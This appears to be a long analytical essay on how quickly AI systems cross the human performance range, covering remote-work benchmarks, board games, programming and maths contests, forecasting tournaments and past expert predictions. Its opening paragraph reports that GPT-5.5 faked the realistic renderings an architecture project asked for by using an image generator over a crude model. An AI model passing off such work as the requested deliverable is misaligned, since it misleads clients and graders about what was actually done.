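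One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why. An architecture project asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 faked them with an image generator. Anyone who opened the design file could see that the 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge that can't operate the design software will miss this. The same weakness makes AI judges unreliable for measuring how far models are from human performance, even when they rank models well.

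OpenAI found a smaller gap on GDPval, where its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. Margondai and colleagues note that agreement among the experts was limited.

### The parts of a job that leave no deliverable

Critics can object that a finished file is only a small part of most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to a client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They accept that an AI could reach 100 percent on their index and still do worse than people at the work it leaves out. Mollick (2026) makes the wider point in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is "just one task among many" in most jobs.

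The objection is weaker for freelance work than for employment. A client who pays $200 for a logo mostly wants the logo, and the index uses work sold on those terms. Epoch AI's test addresses part of the objection by requiring a model to find the relevant context and use the organisation's tools, as a new employee would.

Low scores on deliverables are strong evidence against full automation, but high scores are much weaker evidence for it. An AI that can't draw an acceptable floor plan can't do an architect's job. However, an AI could draw better floor plans than most architects and still be unable to find out what a client wants or deal with a builder who has misread the drawings.

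Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having been trained on the test, would probably have general skills that carry over to new jobs. That may be right, but their index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so even a perfect score would not show that an AI can do all current remote work.

Checking the AI's work also takes time that these comparisons don't count. Margondai and colleagues criticise the popular claim that models do GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. The figure covers only the cost of running the model, not of writing the instructions, checking the result and fitting it into other work. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, not far below the $200 that the median project cost a client. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, a client would also have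 to identify the roughly one in six deliverables that were usable.

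## How fast machines have climbed measured ladders

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used to draw two scales of intelligence in his lectures. The everyday scale ran from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own put a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a much longer line. In his essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he writes that he prefers the longer line for thinking about AI because Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ only by "engine tweaks", while a chimpanzee's brain is very different from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

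The essay compares brain designs and gives no dates. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence on AI progress, rejects the inference that if the human range is narrow, a machine that reaches the bottom will reach the top almost at once. If that inference were right, an AI would never spend years being "proficient but not promotion material".

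Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, replied with historical data. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to beating Kasparov, and backgammon programs took about two. Machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving through the human range gradually. The exceptions she knew of were narrow or easy problems, such as arithmetic.

Small physical differences between people can accompany large differences in performance. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the fastest runners cover 100 metres twice as fast as mediocre ones and a mile four times as fast, although their bodies are nearly the same. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing and one scored 100. AI Impacts suggests that harmful mutations explain part of the variation in intelligence.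 New ones appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people's brains work much worse than others'. A machine can still be hard to design and improve even if breaking a random part makes it far worse.

If that is right, we should expect people to vary a lot no matter how hard it is to build a smarter machine. So the similarity of human brains is poor evidence that machines will cross the human range quickly, and the variation in human performance is equally poor evidence that they will cross it slowly.

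### Attempts to reconcile the two pictures

The blogger Scott Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and tried several ways to reconcile them. He thought mutations could explain why people differ, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein would be comparable to the gap between a mouse and an average person.

Another possibility is that the brain isn't built for tasks like chess. Alexander compares a bad chess player to a child with a powerful computer that only runs Minecraft, who has to build a calculator out of blocks. The worst human play would then be close to the worst possible play, and chess programs would have been within the human range for their whole history. He objected that driving uses abilities that evolution did build, such as recognising objects and steering around them, yet self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between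 the worst and the best human drivers.

Machines might also be far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so that their average falls within the human range. This fits the uneven results of language models on different types of programming problem. Alexander accepted that this happens but found it odd that the average lands in the human range so often.

Alexander ended with the idea that the human range is wide. Suppose a mouse scores 10 on some general scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need another 45 to reach Einstein at the same pace, and most of that time would fall within the human range. Alexander also worried that if evolution raised intelligence so far in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once a design works.

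Yudkowsky has since said he was wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that this had taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village-idiot level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

The answer also depends on which people define the ends of the range. Nearly 40 ranks separate a newcomer to Go from a world champion. But one participant in these discussions guesses that a median person who trained hard could reach a few amateur dan, which would leave only about ten stones between an unusually weak trained player and the best. Most historical crossing times start from untrained beginners, so they include a long stretch of ranks that reflect practice more than talent.

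### Chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to climb from beginner to superhuman. The climb begins in 1957 with the Bernstein program, which was probably the first complete chess program and played at a rating of about 800, roughly the level of a human beginner. Computers therefore spent almost no time below the human range, as Alexander's Minecraft comparison would suggest. The climb ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, above the highest human rating at the time, Kasparov's 2851.

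Both dates are uncertain. The 1957 rating comes from a graph whose author seems to have given no source, and the link between the Swedish list and human ratings is loose. At the average pace of 43 points a year, an error of 100 points in that link would move the crossing by more than two years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match nine years before the crossing, but one short match doesn't show that it would have had the higher rating.

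The climb from about 10,000th in the world to first is harder to date. One informal estimate, given without supporting data, is seven to eight years. At the average pace, the 450 points between 2400 and Kasparov's rating would have taken ten and a half years, and the 630 points that now separate the 10,000th active player from Carlsen would have taken nearly 15. The informal estimate is therefore right only if programs improved 1.3 to 2 times as fast near the top as they did on average.

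The best program on the Swedish list gained another 656 points between 2006 and July 2020, about 47 a year. These ratings show no slowdown or sudden jump as programs passed the best humans. Draws compress ratings at that level, so the later points may represent larger improvements than the earlier ones. AI Impacts also notes that the best players learn from programs, so the human record is probably higher than it would have been without them.

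### Go

According to Grace, the first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were better than human beginners. AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017, so programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to that level.

Go programs made most of the final climb to the top professional level within months. In October 2015 AlphaGo won 5–0 against Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. In March 2016 it won 4–1 against Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the strongest players in the world. The seven ranks from 2-dan to 9-dan span 210 points on the European rating scale, or about two stones. Near the top of that scale, two stones are worth about 560 Elo points.

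The five months between the matches are not an exact measure of how long AlphaGo took to cross the 560-point gap. A 5–0 win sets no upper limit on AlphaGo's lead over Fan Hui, so it may have needed to gain far fewer than 560 points between the matches. It may also have passed his level some time before they played.

Even so, we can estimate the earlier pace for comparison. If Go programs were at 20 kyu in 1987, about the lowest level that fits Grace's description, they would have climbed 26 ranks in 28 years to reach Fan Hui's level, slightly less than one rank a year.

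| Date for reaching the top | Time since the Fan Hui match | Speed-up measured in stones | Speed-up measured in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol match, March 2016 | 5 months | 5 times | 18 times |
| Match with the top-ranked player, May 2017 | 19 months | 1.4 times | 5 times |

By every estimate, AlphaGo's final climb was faster than the earlier climb, but the estimates of how much faster differ by a factor of more than ten. If the starting level in 1987 was higher than assumed, the earlier climb was slower and every estimated speed-up would be larger.

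### Draughts, StarCraft and Jeopardy

AI Impacts dates the first draughts (checkers) program that could challenge a respectable amateur to 1952. About 42 years later, in 1994, a program called Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player in history. AI Impacts has no data on the steps between. In 2007 researchers solved the game, working out the result of perfect play from the starting position. No program can improve on perfect play, so progress beyond the best human lasted at most 13 years.

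StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and command them in real time. Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. He counts from the game's release in 1998, when, according to people who write StarCraft programs, it was already possible to build one that beat a novice without cheating. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz Komincz, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit, 5–0.

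A win over the 13th-ranked player doesn't establish superhuman play, although Korzekwa's summary table labels this stretch "beginner to superhuman". AlphaStar's standing also depends on how quickly it is allowed to issue commands, since a program with no speed limit can win partly by issuing them faster than a person can.

Machine progress at the quiz show Jeopardy has been measured only near the top of the human range. AI Impacts says that programs took two or three years to go from the level of weaker champions to beating the best, which IBM's Watson did in 2011. It guesses that crossing the full human range would take at least a decade.

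| Game | Beginner to expert | Expert to best | Beyond the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 34 to 39 years | 10 to 15 years at the average pace, 7 to 8 by an informal estimate | 656 points in 14 years |
| Go | more than 28 years | 5 to 19 months | 363 Elo points in 5 months of 2017 |
| Draughts | 42 years from good amateur to the best | included in the 42 years | solved after 13 years |
| StarCraft | about 21 years | not measured | not measured |
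| Jeopardy | not measured | 2 to 3 years | not measured |

### Programming contests

Language models have moved through the upper part of the human range in programming much faster than programs did in board games. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites twelve of the world's best programmers to each of two annual finals. The heuristic final sets an open-ended problem, such as planning factory production, whose answers can always be improved. The algorithm final sets mathematical puzzles that need exact solutions.

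An OpenAI model came second in the 2025 heuristic final after leading for most of the ten hours. The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, scored about 9.5 percent more, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). Scores in these contests have no fixed relation to strength, so the margin can't be converted into a rating gap.

In December 2025, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 human participants. The company calls this the first AI win in a major real-time contest of this kind. An earlier version finished 21st out of 1,000 in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*. Yet the winner's rating across all its contests was only 2592, which would place it 66th among active users. A program can win its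 first contest well before it is the best overall, as may have happened with Deep Blue.

The result was clearer at the 2026 finals. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists an extra prize of 600,000 yen for anyone who beat OpenAI's entry and finished first. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI won easily even though the organisers chose a problem meant to favour people. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match OpenAI's score.

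OpenAI also won the algorithm final, where its models had not been good enough to compete the year before. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports scores of 8,300 for OpenAI and 4,300 for the best human. The system solved all five problems, including two that none of the finalists solved. After two hours it had still not solved the two hardest, and one of them took it about three hours. It had usually solved everything in earlier contests within an hour. These two problems show roughly where its limits were in July 2026, which an easier contest would not have shown.

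At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The best team at the 2025 world finals, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems, according to the results site CPHOF. OpenAI's system solved all 12. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who said its first answer was correct on 11 and the hardest problem took nine submissions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its own system solved ten, enough for second place.

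### The informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a yearly contest for school students. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's system placed at the 49th percentile in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. Wizwand's benchmark listing *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025* gives the 2025 scores. According to Ginsburg, Nvidia's system competed on the 2026 problems under the same time and submission limits as the contestants.

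| Year | AI system | AI score, of 600 | Best human score | AI's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | OpenAI | | | 49th percentile |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 533.29 | 591.23 | 6th |
| 2026 | Nvidia | 535.4 | 498.27 | above every contestant |

The best AI score in the table rose by two points between 2025 and 2026, while the best human score fell by 93. The 2026 problems were harder, and the gold-medal threshold dropped from 438 to 361. According to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026), the best human, Xu Qiwen, also said his first day had gone badly.

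Nvidia also ran one standard version of its system on both years' problems. It averaged 502 on the 2025 set, 89 points behind that year's best human, and 522 on the 2026 set, 23 points ahead. Whether a system has passed the best human can depend on which year's problems it gets and how well that year's top contestant does over two days. Nvidia's five repeat runs on the 2026 problems scored between 495 and 546, so at least one scored below Xu. The live run was unofficial, and the olympiad's organisers did not supervise it.

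If contestants' skill follows a bell curve, the climb from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025 covered about 2.1 standard deviations, while the step from there to the typical winner among 330 contestants is only about 0.8. Because the contest is held once a year, its results can't show when in the following year an AI first covered that shorter distance, or how far beyond it the strongest systems now are.

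### The mathematical olympiad

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had 641 contestants, who attempted six problems worth seven points each. AI models from OpenAI and Google each solved five problems within the time limit, scoring 35 out of 42, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Five students had perfect scores (Dawn, 2025), so the best humans still outscored both models.

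The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026) reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's problems in July 2026. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (July 2026). The maximum score is 42, so the contest can no longer show whether an AI is level with those seven or far beyond them.

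Other AI systems did much worse on the same problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially took part and scored 30 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff. It solved four problems completely and earned one point on each of the other two. When its developers let the search continue after the deadline, it found a partial proof for the sixth problem that independent mathematicians graded at four points out of seven. The leading companies' systems can therefore go from the gold cutoff to a perfect score in less than a year while systems built elsewhere are still at the cutoff.

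### Professional forecasters

Forecasting contests have no maximum score that an AI could reach, and nobody knows the answers in advance. The forecasting site Metaculus has compared AI programs ("bots") with professional forecasters since 2024. It combines the forecasts of ten professionals into a team forecast, usually by taking the median, and does the same for ten of the best bots. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

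The head-to-head score is zero when the teams do equally well. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability. A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22 percent higher than the bots did, for example 61 percent rather than 50 percent.

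| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the latest gap too small to distinguish from chance. The bots did not improve steadily over the first four seasons, and Metaculus notes that their true level may have been about −15 throughout. Their scores jumped between mid-2025 and early 2026. In spring 2026 the 95 percent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which excludes the earlier deficits but does not rule out a small lead for either side.

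The change from −1.25 to −0.26 can't show whether the bots have slowed down near the top. It is well within the error, and the professionals are not a fixed reference, because Metaculus asks new questions each season and some seasons' questions may suit bots better. In spring, bots did best on questions that ask for a number and worst on multiple-choice questions, though only nine questions were multiple-choice.

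Individual professionals have kept more of a lead over bots than the professional team has. Nine of the ten beat every individual bot in spring, and four did so in summer. A leaderboard of individuals depends more on luck, but part of the bots' strength seems to come from combining several of them. In spring the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team. Adding weak bots lowers a team's score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer.

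The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone, so the choice of comparison group matters again. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus's own bots placed 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 cup, about the top 7 percent, but also 37th of the 51 participants who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that another developer's bot was leading the summer cup by 20 August 2026. Bots finished in the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

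On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) also found that AI models were probably level with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. Results still vary with how developers set up the models. Metaculus's own bots all use one standard prompt with a news search, and only one of them made the top 20 in spring 2026.

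### Computing power, methods and money

Faster computers, better methods and larger budgets can each shorten a crossing, and the historical record rarely separates their effects. The best figures are for chess, where Grace reports that programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points with each doubling of hardware. If computers doubled in power every two years, the 49-year climb included about 24 doublings, which would account for 740 to 1,470 of the 2,100 points. Better programs and bigger machines must have supplied the rest.

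A bigger budget can help a machine reach a given level sooner by buying computing power that would otherwise take years to become affordable. A machine ten times as powerful as its rivals is 3.3 doublings ahead, which in chess is worth 100 to 200 points, or two to five years of progress at the average pace. Deep Blue was a purpose-built supercomputer, so the nine years between its match with Kasparov and Rybka's rating partly reflect IBM's spending.

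Grace suggests that general AI might scale better than chess programs if it resembles the human brain. In people, brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, and doubling brain size is a change of about seven standard deviations, which implies a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. If intelligence accounts for half of the variation in chess skill, a doubling is worth about 300 Elo points. Climbing from 2400 to the top of the chess list would then take one and a half doublings instead of 8 to 15. Grace calls each of these correlations problematic. The estimate also extrapolates from differences among ordinary people to a brain twice the normal size, which no one has.

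Faster processors helped chess programs from the beginning because counting the pieces a few moves ahead is a good guide to who is winning. A Go stone's value depends on the whole board, so Go programs needed a better way to judge positions, which AlphaGo's neural networks provided.

With AlphaGo, Google also put its money into a problem that much smaller teams had worked on. The participant who guessed at ten stones between trained players argues that a sudden rise in research effort explains most of the fast finish. He guesses that doubling a model's size adds about one stone around the level of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, so ten stones would take a model about a thousand times as large. A company that enters a neglected field can pay for much of that increase at once. Investment in general AI is already too large for anyone to raise it as sharply near the top of the ladder.

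Nvidia's experiments on programming contests separate the effect of training from that of computing power used during the contest. Ginsburg's team tested two models on the 2025 olympiad problems, a small one that uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time and a large one that uses 55 billion.

| IOI 2025 score, of 600 | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt per problem | 130 | 273 |
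| After further training on contest problems | 291 | 304 |
| With five rounds of attempts and corrections | 468 | 502 |

In each round, the system wrote up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten of them and used the scores to guide the next round. This added 177 points for the small model and 198 for the large one. Further training added 161 points for the small model but only 31 for the large one, which started much higher.

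Without further training, the small model scored 272 points when it made 200 attempts per problem and kept the best result on each part. The large model, which is about 18 times bigger, scored almost exactly the same with one attempt. But contestants may submit only 50 programs per problem, and a real system has to choose which ones to submit.

For the live 2026 contest, the team compressed the large model to generate more programs, which made it 3.7 times as fast but lowered each attempt's score by about 7 percentage points. With up to 760 processors, the system could write up to 1,800 programs for each problem. Ginsburg's team describes the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

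OpenAI's AtCoder win probably came more from the model itself. According to The Decoder, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream of the 2026 algorithm final that the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. The system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small amount of software that let it use more computing power during the contest. A gain that large in six months is hard to attribute to extra processors alone, though training a better model also takes more computing power and money.

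Sakana AI's agent won a four-hour contest in December 2025 at a cost of about $1,300, including more than 4,700 calls to OpenAI's and Google's models. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem and ranks 24th in the world at such contests, had expected it to be difficult for language models. After reading the agent's logs, he thought people still reasoned more accurately about how to build a good first plan, and that the agent had won by trying so many things.

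## What forecasters expected of the last steps

People have predicted when machines would reach the top of human skill ladders since at least 1957. On 14 November of that year, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Simon had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, and a journal printed it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

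Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline passed in 1967. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, nearly 30 years later, and no program had a higher rating than every human until about 2006. Simon and Newell knew how weak the programs of their day were. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) quotes a passage in which they credit several computers with "the rudiments of chess". But they misjudged the pace of improvement. Programs took 49 years to climb from beginner level to the top, almost five times as long as they forecast.

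The same speech included a forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that theorem is important enough to count, this forecast was also about 29 years too early.

### Straight lines in chess and Go

Forecasts based on ratings were much more accurate. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil noted that chess programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human rating hardly moved, and he extended that trend to predict a computer champion by 1998. Deep Blue won its match a year before that date, and the top program's rating passed the top human's eight years after it. The size of the error depends on whether one match is enough to show that computers had overtaken humans, but either way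 it is far smaller than Simon and Newell's.

In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue's win at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. By 2014, people who followed Go programs closely expected it to take about ten more years. That was the guess of Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar figure in *Superintelligence* (2014) by extending a recent gain of about one dan rank a year. AlphaGo beat the best players in 2016 and 2017, so extending the trend in a straight line, which had worked in chess, gave a date about seven years too late for Go.

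### StarCraft and radiology

StarCraft is a later case of machines reaching a high professional level and then taking longer than forecasters expected to pass the best people. In 2016, AI researchers' median forecast for beating the best human players was 2020. AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0 in December 2018, which made that forecast look cautious. But when Alexander graded the forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, no AI had yet beaten the best players, and researchers surveyed in 2022 had moved the date to 2025.

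Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an August 2026 article reporting that AI has changed radiologists' work without replacing them. That refutes his advice about training more clearly than his claim about reading scans, because a program could outperform radiologists at reading images and still leave them with plenty to do.

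### What AI researchers expected

The 2016 StarCraft date comes from the first of several surveys led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. She asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about 32 milestones, and 352 responded. For each milestone, they estimated the year by which it had a 50% chance of being achieved. She repeated the questions with the same wording in summer 2022.

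The table shows the milestones closest to the top of a ladder, with the median date from each survey.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best human StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best human Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
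| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, which had been public for almost a year. For publishable theorems, AI Forecast Ledger records that an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found while working with Claude. Some might require a machine to work alone, but de Neufville had already written in August that language models could solve important open problems in mathematics.

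The 2016 survey looked excellent when judged as a whole in 2023. Alexander counted six milestones that researchers had expected too early and six they had expected too late. Only one miss, Angry Birds, fell outside the range the researchers were 90 percent sure of.

The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones had occurred by the time Alexander graded it, all before the median date, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of coming so soon. Some had happened before the survey began. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the median answer in 2022 was 2027. Confusion about an odd question could explain that, so Alexander looked at five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed. Researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected milestones also barely predicted which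 ones happened, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. The dates for elite mathematics moved earlier, by 24 years for the Putnam and 29 for publishable theorems. By 2022, researchers had corrected most of their error on the Putnam, but their date for theorems was still at least 11 years too late.

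Forecasts moved earlier in two other surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, who expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the estimate from the year before.

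Forecast dates for such broad goals depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2016, researchers' median forecast was 2061 for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for when they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. That 77-year gap between nearly identical questions is larger than most of the errors in this section.

### Tournaments with scored probabilities

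A median date is hard to grade because even a well-calibrated one should be too early half the time. Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities, which can be scored.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate forecast on 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025, including when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts 8.6 percent.

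The other three AI questions in the comparison were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (a broad exam) and QuALITY (reading comprehension).

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column implies that the experts gave all four results together roughly a one in 500 chance, and the superforecasters one in 32,000. These figures are too low because the outcomes aren't independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise every score. Even so, the experts did clearly better on AI, although the two groups were almost equally accurate across all the questions they were scored on.

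The same people were too optimistic about clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Their low expectations for AI therefore didn't come from a general belief that technology moves slowly. Individual participants from every group failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend either.

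An earlier tournament showed a similar split between test scores and other measures. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 with clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out when all the questions were pooled, so the pooled check found no bias. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

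Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are very informative about AI. One was the power of the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The finding about benchmarks is more relevant to skill ladders.

### Accurate forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who had recent scores to start from and looked only one year ahead predicted scores well on several benchmarks. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through social media or an AI newsletter. Three-quarters said they had some experience in the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

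The forecasters' most useful prediction for judging the last steps was on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems where 0 is the starting code's performance and 1 is the level human experts reached. The best AI had scored 0.61 at the end of 2024. The median forecast was that AI would pass the experts within a year, with a score of 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13. That score comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have done better.

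Scores on the other four benchmarks are percentages. The last column shows each error in rating points, calculated by treating every task in a benchmark as an equally difficult opponent.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error in percentage points | Error in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 too low | 5 too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 too high | 95 too high |
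| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 too low | 99 too low |
| Cybench (security contests) | 62% | 82% | 20 too low | 178 too low |

The OSWorld error is almost twice the SWE-bench error in percentage points, but the two are nearly equal in rating points because the SWE-bench forecast was close to the maximum score.

The FrontierMath forecast was impressive, since the best score had been 2 percent before OpenAI announced o3, which raised it to 24 percent. On SWE-bench, forecasters expected scores to approach the maximum sooner than they did. Forecasters who expected very powerful AI before 2030 were no more accurate on average than the rest. The group was less accurate on questions outside benchmarks. It predicted that three leading AI companies would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion.

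AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* repeats the exercise for this year, with questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

### Experts on the hardest programming problems

A more recent panel of experts greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public. One question was about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, on which every model in the original 2025 study had scored zero. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from the third quarter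 of 2025.

If the hard problems were all equally difficult, the move from 14 to 33 percent would be worth 192 rating points. Over four years, that is 48 points a year, almost exactly the historical pace of chess programs. But the top rating on LiveCodeBench Pro rose by about 770 points in roughly a year. The benchmark adds new problems every quarter, so later sets may be harder and a score of 33 percent may not last, but the pace the experts expected was too slow by much more than that could explain.

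### When AI would match the best forecasters

The clearest resolved disagreement is about forecasting itself. In a 2025 podcast episode, the statistician Nate Silver estimated that AI would match top human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen estimated one to two. That October, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* tested both estimates against data.

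The benchmark ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap was roughly 15 months of progress. Extending that trend in a straight line gave parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

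By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The separate projections for the benchmark's two kinds of question were also close.

| Questions | Projected parity | First reached |
|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 | July 2026 |
| Generated from data series | June 2026 | May 2026 |
| Taken from prediction markets | March 2026 | July 2026 |

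The projection did well even though some of its data were poor. GPT-4.5 scored well on market questions largely by copying the market prices in its instructions. It gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions.

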